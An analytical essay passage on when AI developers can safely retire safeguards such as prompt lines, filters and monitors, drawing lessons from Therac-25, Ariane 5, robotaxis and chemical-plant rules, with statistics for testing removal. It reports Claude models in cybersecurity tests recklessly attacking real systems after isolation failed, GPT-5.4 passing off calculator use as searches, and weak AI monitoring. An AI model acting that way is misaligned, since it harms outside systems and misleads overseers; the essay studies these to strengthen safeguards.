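Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude chat apps, so outsiders can see which instructions it drops. It has removed corrective lines, and several observers have reported that it does so once training covers the behavior, though this explanation is mostly inference.

Breunig (2025) compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The older prompt contained short fixes for well-known mistakes, such as an instruction to count letters step by step, and the newer one contained none of them. Breunig asked the new model how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", and it answered correctly without the instruction. He concluded that Anthropic had "almost certainly" trained the fixes into the model. One question is weak evidence, but it did test the model without the safeguard.

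In April 2026, Anthropic removed two more lines from the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, one against describing actions between asterisks and one against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, wrote that this was "presumably" because the new model no longer had these habits. The reason for a third removal is clearer. The old prompt included a line stating that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model's knowledge ended too early to confirm it. The new model's knowledge ran to January 2026, so the line was no longer needed.

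The line about "genuinely" came back in September in the prompt for a different model, Claude Fable 5.1. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style. Whatever had made the line unnecessary for Opus 4.7 had not carried over to Fable.

An instruction can also disappear from the published prompt and still be in force. Fable 5.1's prompt no longer mentions the tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, but when Willison asked about the tool, the model described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to a part of its instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. The model's account could be wrong. If it is right, anyone who compared only the published prompts would have wrongly concluded that the rules were gone.

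Anthropic has also cut instructions from its coding agent, Claude Code, because they made the model work less well. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, says that the Fable 5 generation works better with fewer instructions and that examples tend to constrain it. He was talking about the quality of the agent's work, so the cut is poor evidence that the model has absorbed any safety rule.

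Most of the deleted lines concerned style or facts, while the rules about harm mostly grew. Claude 4's prompt added a long passage on malicious code. Opus 4.7's prompt greatly expanded the section on child safety and added one on eating disorders. Fable 5.1's prompt added limits on advice about illegal drugs and on reproducing song lyrics. The lyrics limit appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic. But Fable 5.1's prompt also dropped a set of rules from Fable 5's that discouraged emotional dependence, for instance by telling Claude not to invite users to keep talking. Willison reports no explanation from Anthropic for the removal.

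This pattern makes sense. If Anthropic wrongly drops a line about the word "honestly", users will notice within hours and nobody will be hurt. Wrongly dropping a line about eating disorders could do serious harm before anyone traced the problem to the prompt.

### Safeguards that companies kept or added

Some external safeguards have become more important because the model's own behavior weakened. GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text than its predecessor, so OpenAI added safeguards outside the model to compensate. In OpenAI's tests, which exclude those safeguards, scores for disallowed sexual content then fell from 94.0% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 85.7% for GPT-5.3 and 80.6% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI relies on an additional safeguard to keep graphic material from users.

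This is the reverse of retiring a safeguard, because a filter now does work that the model's weights used to do. The case resembles Sagan's worry that people relax when they have a backup, although the cards don't show that the filter caused the decline. Whether or not it did, OpenAI would now have to retrain the model before removing the filter.

Anthropic kept outside checks on Claude Fable 5 too, including the visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

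A monitor that blocks nothing can also be worth keeping. In June 2025 OpenAI updated o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to change the length of its responses. The update had nothing to do with safety, but automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content, and OpenAI withdrew the update less than a week after release. Without the monitor, the company might have had to wait for complaints.

### When isolation failed during tests

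A company can also lose a safeguard without deciding to remove it. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

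Isolation is an external safeguard because it limits what a model can reach, regardless of what the model tries to do. Without it, the only protection left was the models' own caution. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and recklessly continued their tasks. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

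The incidents show a problem with relying on trained-in caution as a backup. If a model is careful with real systems and freer in simulations, its caution depends on correctly identifying which one it is in. The same mistake removed the isolation and made the instructions false, so both layers failed. The incidents don't show how Claude behaves in ordinary use, because the models had been asked to attack systems and given false information about where those systems were.

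Network isolation is also much easier to check than a model's judgment. Before each test, a simple program can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and cancel the run if it connects. Littlewood and Rushby's argument supports using simple, exactly defined layers like network isolation.

### Safety that depends on limited capability

A model may also seem safe without a safeguard because it isn't yet capable enough to do much harm. In an October 2026 review, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

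If developers consider a model safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, they can't carry that assurance over to the next model. Suppose a company removes such a model's monitor and nothing goes wrong for a year. That is very little evidence about whether the model's successor needs the monitor.

METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An active safeguard may therefore protect less than outsiders assume, because they can't check it without seeing its failures.

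### What company policies and laws require

Written rules cover adding safeguards more than removing them. A typical example is OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI summarizes as a commitment that includes "implementing safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk for highly capable models." The duty begins when a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity, and the company added safeguards for both.

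This wording requires a result but doesn't specify how much of the protection must come from outside the model. The framework probably didn't cover the router, since the GPT-5.2 card assesses three areas under it (biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and reports the mental health scores separately.

The 2025 version of the framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements in one situation, when a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. Both clauses depend on what competitors do, not on whether a model has learned to do a safeguard's work. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is more relevant because it calls for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards are sufficient, and provides for updating that argument after release.

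California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. A developer that removes one filter without changing the framework document may not have to justify the removal. The law also targets catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would be hard to apply to a router for distressed users.

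New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports can show that removing a safeguard was a mistake, but only after something has gone wrong.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closest to covering the retirement of a safeguard. Signatories write a report explaining why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable, and they must update it if they have reason to think that explanation has been materially undermined. If the explanation relied on a filter, removing the filter would seem to require an update, in which the developer would have to argue that the risk was still acceptable without it.

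### What case reports can prove

The incidents with Claude show that a model's training won't always hold it back when its isolation fails. But four incidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires the number of times a model could have reached a real system and held back.

Case reports are also poor evidence of cause. Since December 2025, ChatGPT's default model has changed several times and OpenAI has added new safeguards around it, so a change in how distressed users fare could have many explanations. A lack of reported harm is weak evidence too, because removing a safeguard can remove the record of what it would have caught. The companies also choose most of the information that outsiders see.

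From December, free users had GPT-5.2 Instant without the router, while Plus and Pro subscribers could use the same model with it. The two groups differ in many ways, such as how they use ChatGPT, but OpenAI could still have compared how often each received a bad reply in conversations about self-harm, before and after the change. The safety results it published with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant do not include this comparison.

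## Removed safety checks in medicine, rocketry, driving and chemical plants

AI companies have been retiring safeguards for only a few years. Older industries have removed checks too, and in some cases public investigators later worked out in detail what the removed check would have done.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays takes a much stronger electron beam, which has to hit a metal target before any radiation reaches the patient. If the strong beam fires with the target out of place, the patient receives a massive overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that stop the beam when the machine is set up wrongly. The manufacturer left much of this checking to software in the Therac-25.

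*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator who corrected a typing mistake quickly could leave the machine set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. In a later accident in Yakima, Washington, the program skipped its check on the position of the machine's parts because a counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass through a routine. The same software ran the machine and checked it, so a single bug could cause an error and hide it.

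The Therac-25's manufacturer had reused code from older machines, and its safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. But the older Therac-20 contained the same bug that caused the Tyler deaths. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20's interlocks had limited the harm. At a University of Chicago center, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students used it, because the interlocks were catching the software's errors. The staff treated this as a nuisance, and a physicist there connected it to the bug only after the Tyler accidents.

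A language model behind a filter can build up the same kind of misleading record if nobody counts what the filter blocks. But nobody had trained the Therac-25's software to reproduce the interlocks' decisions, so the case only shows what happens when a developer assumes that a controller can do a safeguard's work without being trained to.

In 1987 the Therac-25's manufacturer added a hardware circuit that measures the radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse if the level is unsafe. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit works whatever caused the overdose, so its designers didn't have to find every bug first. Such independence is easy to lose. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written about 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that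 survive.

### Ariane 5 and a check that Ariane 4 did not need

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996, because its guidance computer was missing a check. The program converted some measurements into a number format with a limited range, and an unprotected conversion stopped the computer if the value was too large.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why the check was missing. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

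This held for one of the three, a value related to horizontal velocity, only on the older Ariane 4, which used almost the same guidance system and never had the failure. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value went out of range and the backup computer shut down. The active computer, which was running identical software, shut down about a twentieth of a second later.

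The omission had been harmless on the earlier rocket but destroyed its successor. The Ariane partners had agreed not to include the new rocket's trajectory in the guidance system's requirements, so nobody tested the system against it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. An AI developer would repeat the mistake by testing one model without its filter and then leaving the filter off for the next model. Testing the new model would be harder than testing the guidance system, because users' future requests don't follow a planned trajectory.

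The engineers' reasoning was also hard to find. The source code contained no direct reference to it, and the board described the assumption as "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review." The board recommended giving justification documents the same attention as code.

The accident also offers some support for removing obsolete features, because the software that failed was serving no purpose at the time. It aligned the guidance system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which on Ariane 4 allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board recommended that no software function run in flight unless it is needed. An obsolete AI safeguard can similarly cause trouble if everyone is reluctant to remove it.

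### Uber's test car and Volvo's brakes

On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons why Volvo's safety system was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency, and was therefore not claiming that its software had learned to do the work of Volvo's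 system.

Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the crash. In the fall of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly affected by drugs, also contributed.

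Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, while the real car hit her at 39. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably too favorable. Even so, a simpler system that shared none of Uber's software might well have caught a failure in that software.

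Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with Volvo's braking switched on and two people in each car. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. These changes fixed a real conflict between the two systems while keeping both. AI safeguards can conflict too, for example when several filters together refuse far more harmless requests than any one of them would alone. The Uber case suggests trying to fix such a conflict before switching off a safeguard.

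The crash also shows why a human reviewer may be a poor replacement for an automatic check. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people who watch a machine do well for long enough stop watching closely, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Someone who spends all day approving an AI agent's actions, nearly all of them harmless, is in much the same position.

### Waymo's withdrawal of safety drivers

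Accident reports are a biased sample, because investigators write them when something has gone wrong, and few people study the removal of a safety check that caused no harm. The Therac-25, Ariane 5 and Uber cases therefore can't show how often removing a check leads to disaster.

Robotaxis are a fairer test, because US regulators require companies to report crashes whether or not a person is in the car to supervise. A safety driver also works like a runtime filter on an AI model, and the company uses the driver's interventions to improve the software until it can drive alone.

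Waymo estimated in advance what its safety drivers were preventing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done in the next few seconds, using the software it was running at the time. Newer software would have made the results look better, but its developers had already learned from those incidents.

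More than 99.9% of takeovers were not needed to avoid contact. In the rest, the simulation predicted 29 contacts with other road users, ranging from a touch to a crash. With an operator aboard, the cars also had 17 real contacts, and they had one more in 65,000 miles of driving without an operator. Without the operators there would have been about 46 contacts rather than 17, so the operators' conditional catch rate was roughly 63%. They also prevented five of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag inflated or would have.

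The operators were therefore still useful when Waymo began to withdraw them, but Waymo argued that the cars would be safe enough alone. Nearly all the contacts involved an error by another road user, and Waymo expected none, real or simulated, to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. The simulations depended on Waymo's own model of how other drivers react, and Schwall and colleagues describe such results as informative but not definitive.

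Waymo also set out in advance how it would decide whether to remove the human driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls for performance criteria for each new software version or area, and for an analysis of risks that arise only when no human is in the car, such as how it stops safely after a breakdown. If the analysis doesn't establish readiness, Waymo delays the change. The company makes this judgment itself, so outsiders have to trust that it would wait. It did move gradually, and in early 2020 only 5% to 10% of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides around Phoenix had no one at the wheel.

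By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco, but slightly above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

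These figures compare Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars under supervision. They show that the unsupervised cars are safer than the drivers they replace, but a safety driver might still prevent some of the remaining crashes. Chatbots have no equally obvious standard of comparison. A developer that retires a filter has to decide how much harm is acceptable without it, and might be tempted to choose a level its model already meets.

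### Tesla's removal of in-car monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human monitor in the front seat of each. According to Electrek, chief executive Elon Musk promised several times that fall to remove the monitors by the end of the year. On January 22, 2026, Tesla started offering rides without monitors in "a few" of its cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

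Tesla's service had reported 14 crashes by then, all with monitors aboard. Fortune (2026) estimated the rate at one crash every 57,000 miles. Electrek noted that Tesla had not disclosed how many other crashes the monitors had prevented. Waymo had published its own figure before it expanded driverless service. Without Tesla's figure, nobody outside the company could estimate how many more crashes would happen once the monitors were removed.

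In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The claim depends on what counts as notable. A newsletter critical of the company used Tesla's filings with the federal regulator to count three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). One of the August and September crashes sent someone to the hospital.

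That makes 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or roughly one every 80,000 miles. On this crude count, Tesla's cars crashed less often without monitors than with them. But the two periods differ in software, streets and fleet size, the mileage figures are estimates, and the counts include minor crashes and ones that other drivers caused. The software may have improved, and a monitor might have prevented some of the 24 crashes, so the data don't show whether removing the monitors made the service more dangerous.

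Tesla still has people who can drive a car remotely when it gets stuck, and this backup has itself caused crashes. Motorhead counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, when a remote operator drove a car carrying a safety monitor up a curb and into a metal fence. Outsiders learned late that remote driving had caused crashes because Tesla had asked the regulator to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential business information.

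In September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* that the regulator was evaluating the rollout a day later. Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had been in eight crashes by mid-November. Without the miles driven, that number is weak evidence of how safe the car is. Tesla could put human monitors back into its older cars overnight, but removing them is much harder to reverse in a Cybercab, where a monitor would have no steering wheel to use. Publishing a model's weights after retiring its filter is similarly hard to reverse.

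Driving is still an easier case than language. Crashes are hard to miss, while a harmful answer may leave no visible trace, and few people on the road are trying to make a robotaxi fail.

### What counts as a safeguard in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers have formal rules for judging safeguards. In one common method, layer of protection analysis, they take an event that could start an accident, such as a cooling system failure, and identify which safeguards would stop it from becoming a disaster. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out the method in a 2001 book. A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

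To be effective, a layer must be able to stop the particular accident, so a relief valve that is too small for the pressure doesn't count. Engineers also generally require a layer to stop at least 90% of the accidents that reach it. Anthropic's first classifiers would have met that standard on the company's own jailbreak test, where they caught about 95% of the attacks that got past the model. Llama Guard 3, which caught 5% in the test described earlier, would not, and neither would Waymo's safety drivers in 2019. A plant can keep a weaker safeguard, but its engineers can't include it in the calculation that shows the plant is safe.

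An independent layer must work even when the other layers have failed, and it must not be affected by whatever started the accident. Suppose a reactor overheats because its temperature sensor is stuck. An alarm that reads the same sensor will stay silent, so it can't count as an independent layer, but a valve that opens mechanically under pressure can. Similarly, if an accident starts when an AI model agrees to a dangerous request, the model's safety training has already failed and can't count as a layer against that accident. Better training makes such accidents start less often, but it can't replace the filter as a layer.

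A safety layer is auditable if someone can test it and check from records that it works as well as the analysis assumes. Inspectors can take a relief valve off a plant and measure the pressure at which it opens. They can test a separate AI filter in a similar way, but when the behavior is trained into the model, there is no separate part to test.

### Management of change

The US rule 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1992, covers plants that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. Before such a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must follow a written procedure that addresses five matters. An AI company could use the same list before retiring a filter:

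| The rule requires | For an AI filter |
|---|---|
| The technical basis for the change | Evidence that the model no longer needs the filter |
| Its effect on safety and health | An estimate of the harmful outputs that will now get through |
| Changes to operating procedures | How staff will notice failures without the filter's log |
| The period the change will last | The model versions and uses it covers, and when it expires |
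| Who must authorize it | Someone other than the team that pays for the filter |

The rule lets each company decide who authorizes a change, so the condition in the last row is stricter than the law. The plant must also inform and train the affected workers before it restarts the process, and it must review its whole hazard analysis at least every five years. Five years would be far too long for an AI product whose model changes every few months.

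The rule exempts a "replacement in kind," such as swapping a worn valve for one of the same specification. A new version of a language model would not qualify, because even a better model can fail on requests that the old one handled correctly. Under a rule like this, developers would have to revisit the decision to retire the filter with each new model.

Such a procedure would probably have helped at Uber, since someone would have had to write down what would replace Volvo's automatic braking systems. The NTSB criticized Uber for disabling those systems "without replacing their full capabilities." But the rule doesn't set a standard for approving a change, so a company can complete all the paperwork and still approve a bad one. The Ariane partners had agreed at several contractual levels to leave some variables unprotected, but this didn't help because nobody had compared the assumption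 behind the decision with the new rocket's trajectory.

### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

Process safety also offers the strongest argument for building safety in. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, argued in the 1970s that engineers were too quick to add protective equipment to dangerous plants when they could make the plants less dangerous. He summed up the idea as "what you don't have, can't leak" and called the approach inherently safer design. Its main methods are to use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant.

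Nitroglycerin manufacturers once made the explosive in batches of about a ton, and workers had to watch the temperature constantly. Later plants used a small continuous reactor that held about a kilogram. An explosion was still possible, but it would be far smaller, even if every instrument failed.

Workplace safety has a similar ranking, called the hierarchy of controls. It puts eliminating a hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineered protections such as guards and interlocks, rules and training, and protective clothing. Elimination ranks above guards because guards need maintenance and people can switch them off. At Bhopal in India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands of people in 1984, the storage tank's refrigeration had been shut down and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. The chemical was an intermediate product,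 and Kletz pointed out that the plant had not needed to store large amounts of it.

Supporters of distillation can make the same case. A model that behaves safely by itself doesn't depend on a filter that can break, fall out of date, disappear through a configuration error or be forgotten. If training removes the hazard, training ranks above any filter in the hierarchy.

Whether training removes the hazard depends on how much harm the model could still do if the training failed. The small nitroglycerin reactor holds only a kilogram, which limits the explosion if its controls fail. Safety training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so a model that fails to refuse can give the whole dangerous answer. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless lists could make it answer harmful requests because the lists weakened its tendency to refuse, and it already had the knowledge to answer.

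A model's learned refusal to share dangerous knowledge is therefore another guard. It most resembles training a worker to follow a rule, which the hierarchy ranks below engineered protections such as a separate filter. The ranking shouldn't decide the matter alone, since a well-trained model can easily be more reliable than a poor filter, but it gives no reason to prefer the trained-in behavior.

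The argument for training is stronger when the hazard is a habit. When a chatbot insults people without provocation, most of the problem is its tendency to insult, not any dangerous information it reveals. Training that weakens this tendency reduces the hazard at its source, much as using a chemical under milder conditions does. But training may not eliminate the hazard. Facebook's distilled chatbot still gave unsafe replies in 44 of 180 hostile dialogues.

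Some changes to AI systems do remove a hazard in Kletz's sense. A developer can exclude weapon-making instructions from the training data, although the model might still find them with a search tool. A company can use a less capable model for work that doesn't need a stronger one. It can also give an agent read-only access to a database. A filter that blocks deletions then has nothing to block, as long as the agent has no other way to write to the database and nobody later restores its write access.

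## Tests that could justify switching a safeguard off

Most filters still block something, unlike a deletion filter on a read-only agent. The developer therefore has to estimate how much a filter blocks and decide whether people can do without that protection.

Most published guidance covers whether a set of safeguards is good enough to launch with, not whether one can later be removed. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, asks developers to state what the safeguards must prevent, list them, gather evidence that they work (partly from outsiders), plan regular reassessments, and write a justification based on all of this. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write such a justification for an imaginary AI assistant capable of helping with large-scale harm. One of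 the justification's main claims is that the safeguards will stay in place for the whole deployment. Removing a filter makes that claim false, so the developer has to rebuild the argument without that filter.

Neither guide explains how to do that. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there isn't even an agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. A developer who wants to retire a filter can take some steps from the guides but has to work out others from statistics and the practice of older industries.

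### Counting what the filter still catches

The first step is to count the cases that only the filter catches while it is still running. The guides don't include this step, but it follows from the formula for the cost of removal, $N \times m \times c$.

Developers can usually count an output filter's unique catches from its log, as long as the log includes the draft answers. The model actually wrote every blocked answer, so reviewers only have to read them and discard the false alarms. If the filter blocked 400 answers last month and reviewers judge 250 of them harmful, it made 250 unique catches. If the filter cut an answer off partway, the developer may also need to let the model finish it offline to see how harmful it would have become.

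An input filter is harder to assess, because the model never saw the requests the filter blocked and might have refused them. The developer has to replay those requests offline with the filter off. Suppose the filter blocked 10,000 requests in a month. The developer draws 1,000 at random, has the model answer each one five times because its answers vary, and finds 60 harmful answers among the 5,000. At that rate of 1.2%, the filter makes about 120 unique catches a month. If a second filter will stay in place, the developer should also run the replayed answers through it and count only the harmful ones it lets through.

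OpenAI already uses replay for a related purpose, forecasting a new model's behavior before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having a new model write a replacement. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well this forecasts misbehavior after release. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Replay's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

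One forecast was much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search, and it did so 21 times as often as replay had predicted. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4, compared the replayed rate with the original one, and found that most of the error came from differences between the replay environment and the real product. A developer can run the same check before trusting a replayed count of unique catches.

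Replay is harder still for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and nobody should test an unfiltered agent on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. When that model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, a judge could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources.

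Harmful answers that the filter misses don't affect the decision to remove it, because users get those answers either way. If the model fails on 100 requests and the filter stops 40 of those failures, the other 60 matter a great deal to whether the product is safe enough, and may be a reason to get a better filter, but the developer doesn't need to find them to decide on removal. This saves a lot of work, because the developer can look for the 40 among the cases the filter blocked instead of searching all the traffic it passed.

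A count of the answers an output classifier blocks leaves out what the classifier does for other safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the classifiers log suspicious requests, and the developer bans users who repeatedly make them. The developer also updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours, using training data that includes jailbreaks the output classifier has detected. Switching off that classifier would make the bans less effective and delay fixes for jailbreaks.

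### What a count of zero proves

A developer may find no unique catches at all, which is encouraging but proves less than it seems to. If the filter's true rate of unique catches is $p$ per harmful attempt, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a zero 5% of the time is

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if an event never occurs in $n$ trials, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about $3/n$. To show that the rate of unique catches is below 1 in 100,000 harmful attempts, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 harmful attempts without one. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, collecting that many takes about 300 million requests in ordinary traffic.

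The rule also works for periods of time. A month with no unique catches is compatible with a true average as high as three a month, or 36 a year, if traffic stays the same. One catch raises that limit to about 4.7 a month, and two raise it to about 6.3.

Developers can easily overestimate $n$. Suppose a developer takes 500 harmful requests and has software reword each one 600 times, producing 300,000 prompts. The rewordings resemble one another, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the next. With a correlation of only 0.1 between rewordings of the same request, the standard correction for clustered samples reduces the 300,000 to about 5,000 independent attempts. The limit then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,600. Grading errors also increase the number of attempts needed. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful answers, the developer needs 375,000 attempts instead of 300,000.

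### Showing that the loss is small enough

Most filters that have been running for a while will have caught some failures that nothing else caught, so the developer has to show that missing such failures would be tolerable. The usual significance test is unsuitable for this, because a small enough trial will show "no significant difference" between almost any two systems.

Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test when they want to replace a treatment with one that is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Before the trial, they choose a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. The AI guides don't require this test, but a developer who wants to retire a safeguard also needs to know whether any loss of protection would be acceptably small.

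Suppose the developer decides to accept at most 50 additional harmful answers per 100,000 harmful requests, and compares users with the filter on against users with it off:

| Harmful requests in each group | Harmful answers, filter on | Harmful answers, filter off | Increase per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 24 | 20 | −45 to 85 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 120 | 20 | −9 to 49 |

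Neither trial shows a significant difference. The smaller one fails the non-inferiority test because the true increase could be as high as 85, while the larger one narrowly passes.

Replay can measure the filter's effect with less data than a live comparison. The developer takes one set of answers and checks what the filter would have done with each. The difference between filter on and filter off then consists entirely of unique catches, with no random variation between two groups of users. Twenty unique catches in 100,000 attempts give an interval of about 12 to 31. But replay can't show how people change their behavior once the filter is gone, so the live comparison is still worth making where it is safe.

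The company should base the margin on how much additional harm it would accept, not on the test results. If the product receives 2 million harmful requests a year, a margin of 50 per 100,000 allows up to 1,000 additional harmful answers a year, and someone at the company should be willing to defend that number before seeing any results. Testers should also compare later versions of the model with the original filtered system, because small losses can add up, as they did in ChatGPT's self-harm scores. If each of five updates only has to come within 50 per 100,000 of the previous version, the product can end up 250 per 100,000 worse than the original system without failing a test.

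### Failures too rare to test for

For the worst harms, even one additional failure in a million attempts may be too many, and testing can't practically confirm a low enough rate. Butler and Finelli described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for aircraft software, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the rule of three requires three times that much testing without a failure. Redundancy doesn't help, they argued, because engineers can claim more reliability than their tests show only by assuming that the redundant parts fail independently, which they can't test either.

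Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers start with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate, a program that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a filter that made no unique catches last year has roughly an even chance of making at least one next year, which is acceptable for a filter that guards against swearing.

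AI developers can run more tests than aircraft engineers can because many copies of a model can answer requests at once, so 300,000 attempts is realistic. But more tests help only if they resemble what people will actually send, and for rare harms the developer has few real examples to copy. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of 1 million. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

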